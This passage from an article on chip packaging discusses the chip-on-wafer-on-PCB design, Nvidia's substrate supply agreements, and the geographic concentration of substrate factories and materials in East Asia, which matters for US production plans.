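A more radical design, called chip-on-wafer-on-PCB (CoWoP), would eliminate the substrate by mounting the interposer directly on the circuit board. This would shorten the signal and power paths and avoid the substrate shortage. But to replace the substrate, the board would need much finer wiring than usual, and it would have to stay flat enough for thousands of tiny bumps over a far larger area. A fault in the board could also ruin the expensive processor attached to it.

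Press reports in mid-2025 said Nvidia was testing CoWoP, a packaging method that eliminates the package substrate. In 2026 it nevertheless launched Rubin on a conventional substrate and committed billions of dollars to substrate factories that will open in 2027 and 2028, so it probably doesn't expect to abandon substrates by the end of the decade. If it did switch, the suppliers would lose the most, because they would have to find other customers for their new lines just as their largest one left.

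### Where the factories are

All the substrate expansions in Nvidia's October and November agreements are in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Spreading them over three countries protects Nvidia against a fire or a long power cut at any one plant. It gives less protection against an earthquake or a blockade in northern Taiwan, where Kinsus's Youth campus and Unimicron's Guangfu plant are in neighbouring districts and TSMC has its headquarters and several of its factories. Either event could stop the production of processors and substrates together, and spare substrates from Ono or Sejong would then be of limited use.

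Material supply is more concentrated than substrate production. Lines in all three countries depend on Nittobo's glass and Ajinomoto's film, both mainly from Japan. The 2020 fire at Nittobo disrupted customers well beyond Japan, and the company is building its new plant in Fukushima, a region with frequent strong earthquakes. Nittobo's expansion in Taiwan shifts some of the dependence from Japan to Taiwan.

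On 1 December 2026, Nvidia announced that it and its partners were expanding production in the United States, where they plan to make up to $500 billion worth of computing infrastructure. Nvidia's summary names Amkor, Corning, Lumentum, Micron, Texas Instruments, TSMC and Wistron as partners, none of which supplies Nvidia with substrates. IT之家's plant-by-plant account covers chips, memory, packaging, optical parts, server assembly, and power and cooling equipment, but lists no substrate factory.

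TSMC can make a processor in Arizona and Amkor can package it nearby, but the substrate will still have to come from Asia. Shipping is easy because substrates are light and valuable enough to send by air. If deliveries stopped, however, the American packaging plants could work only until their stocks ran out. A new substrate factory in the United States would face the same wait for machines, slow rise in yield and dependence on Japanese cloth and film as one in Asia.
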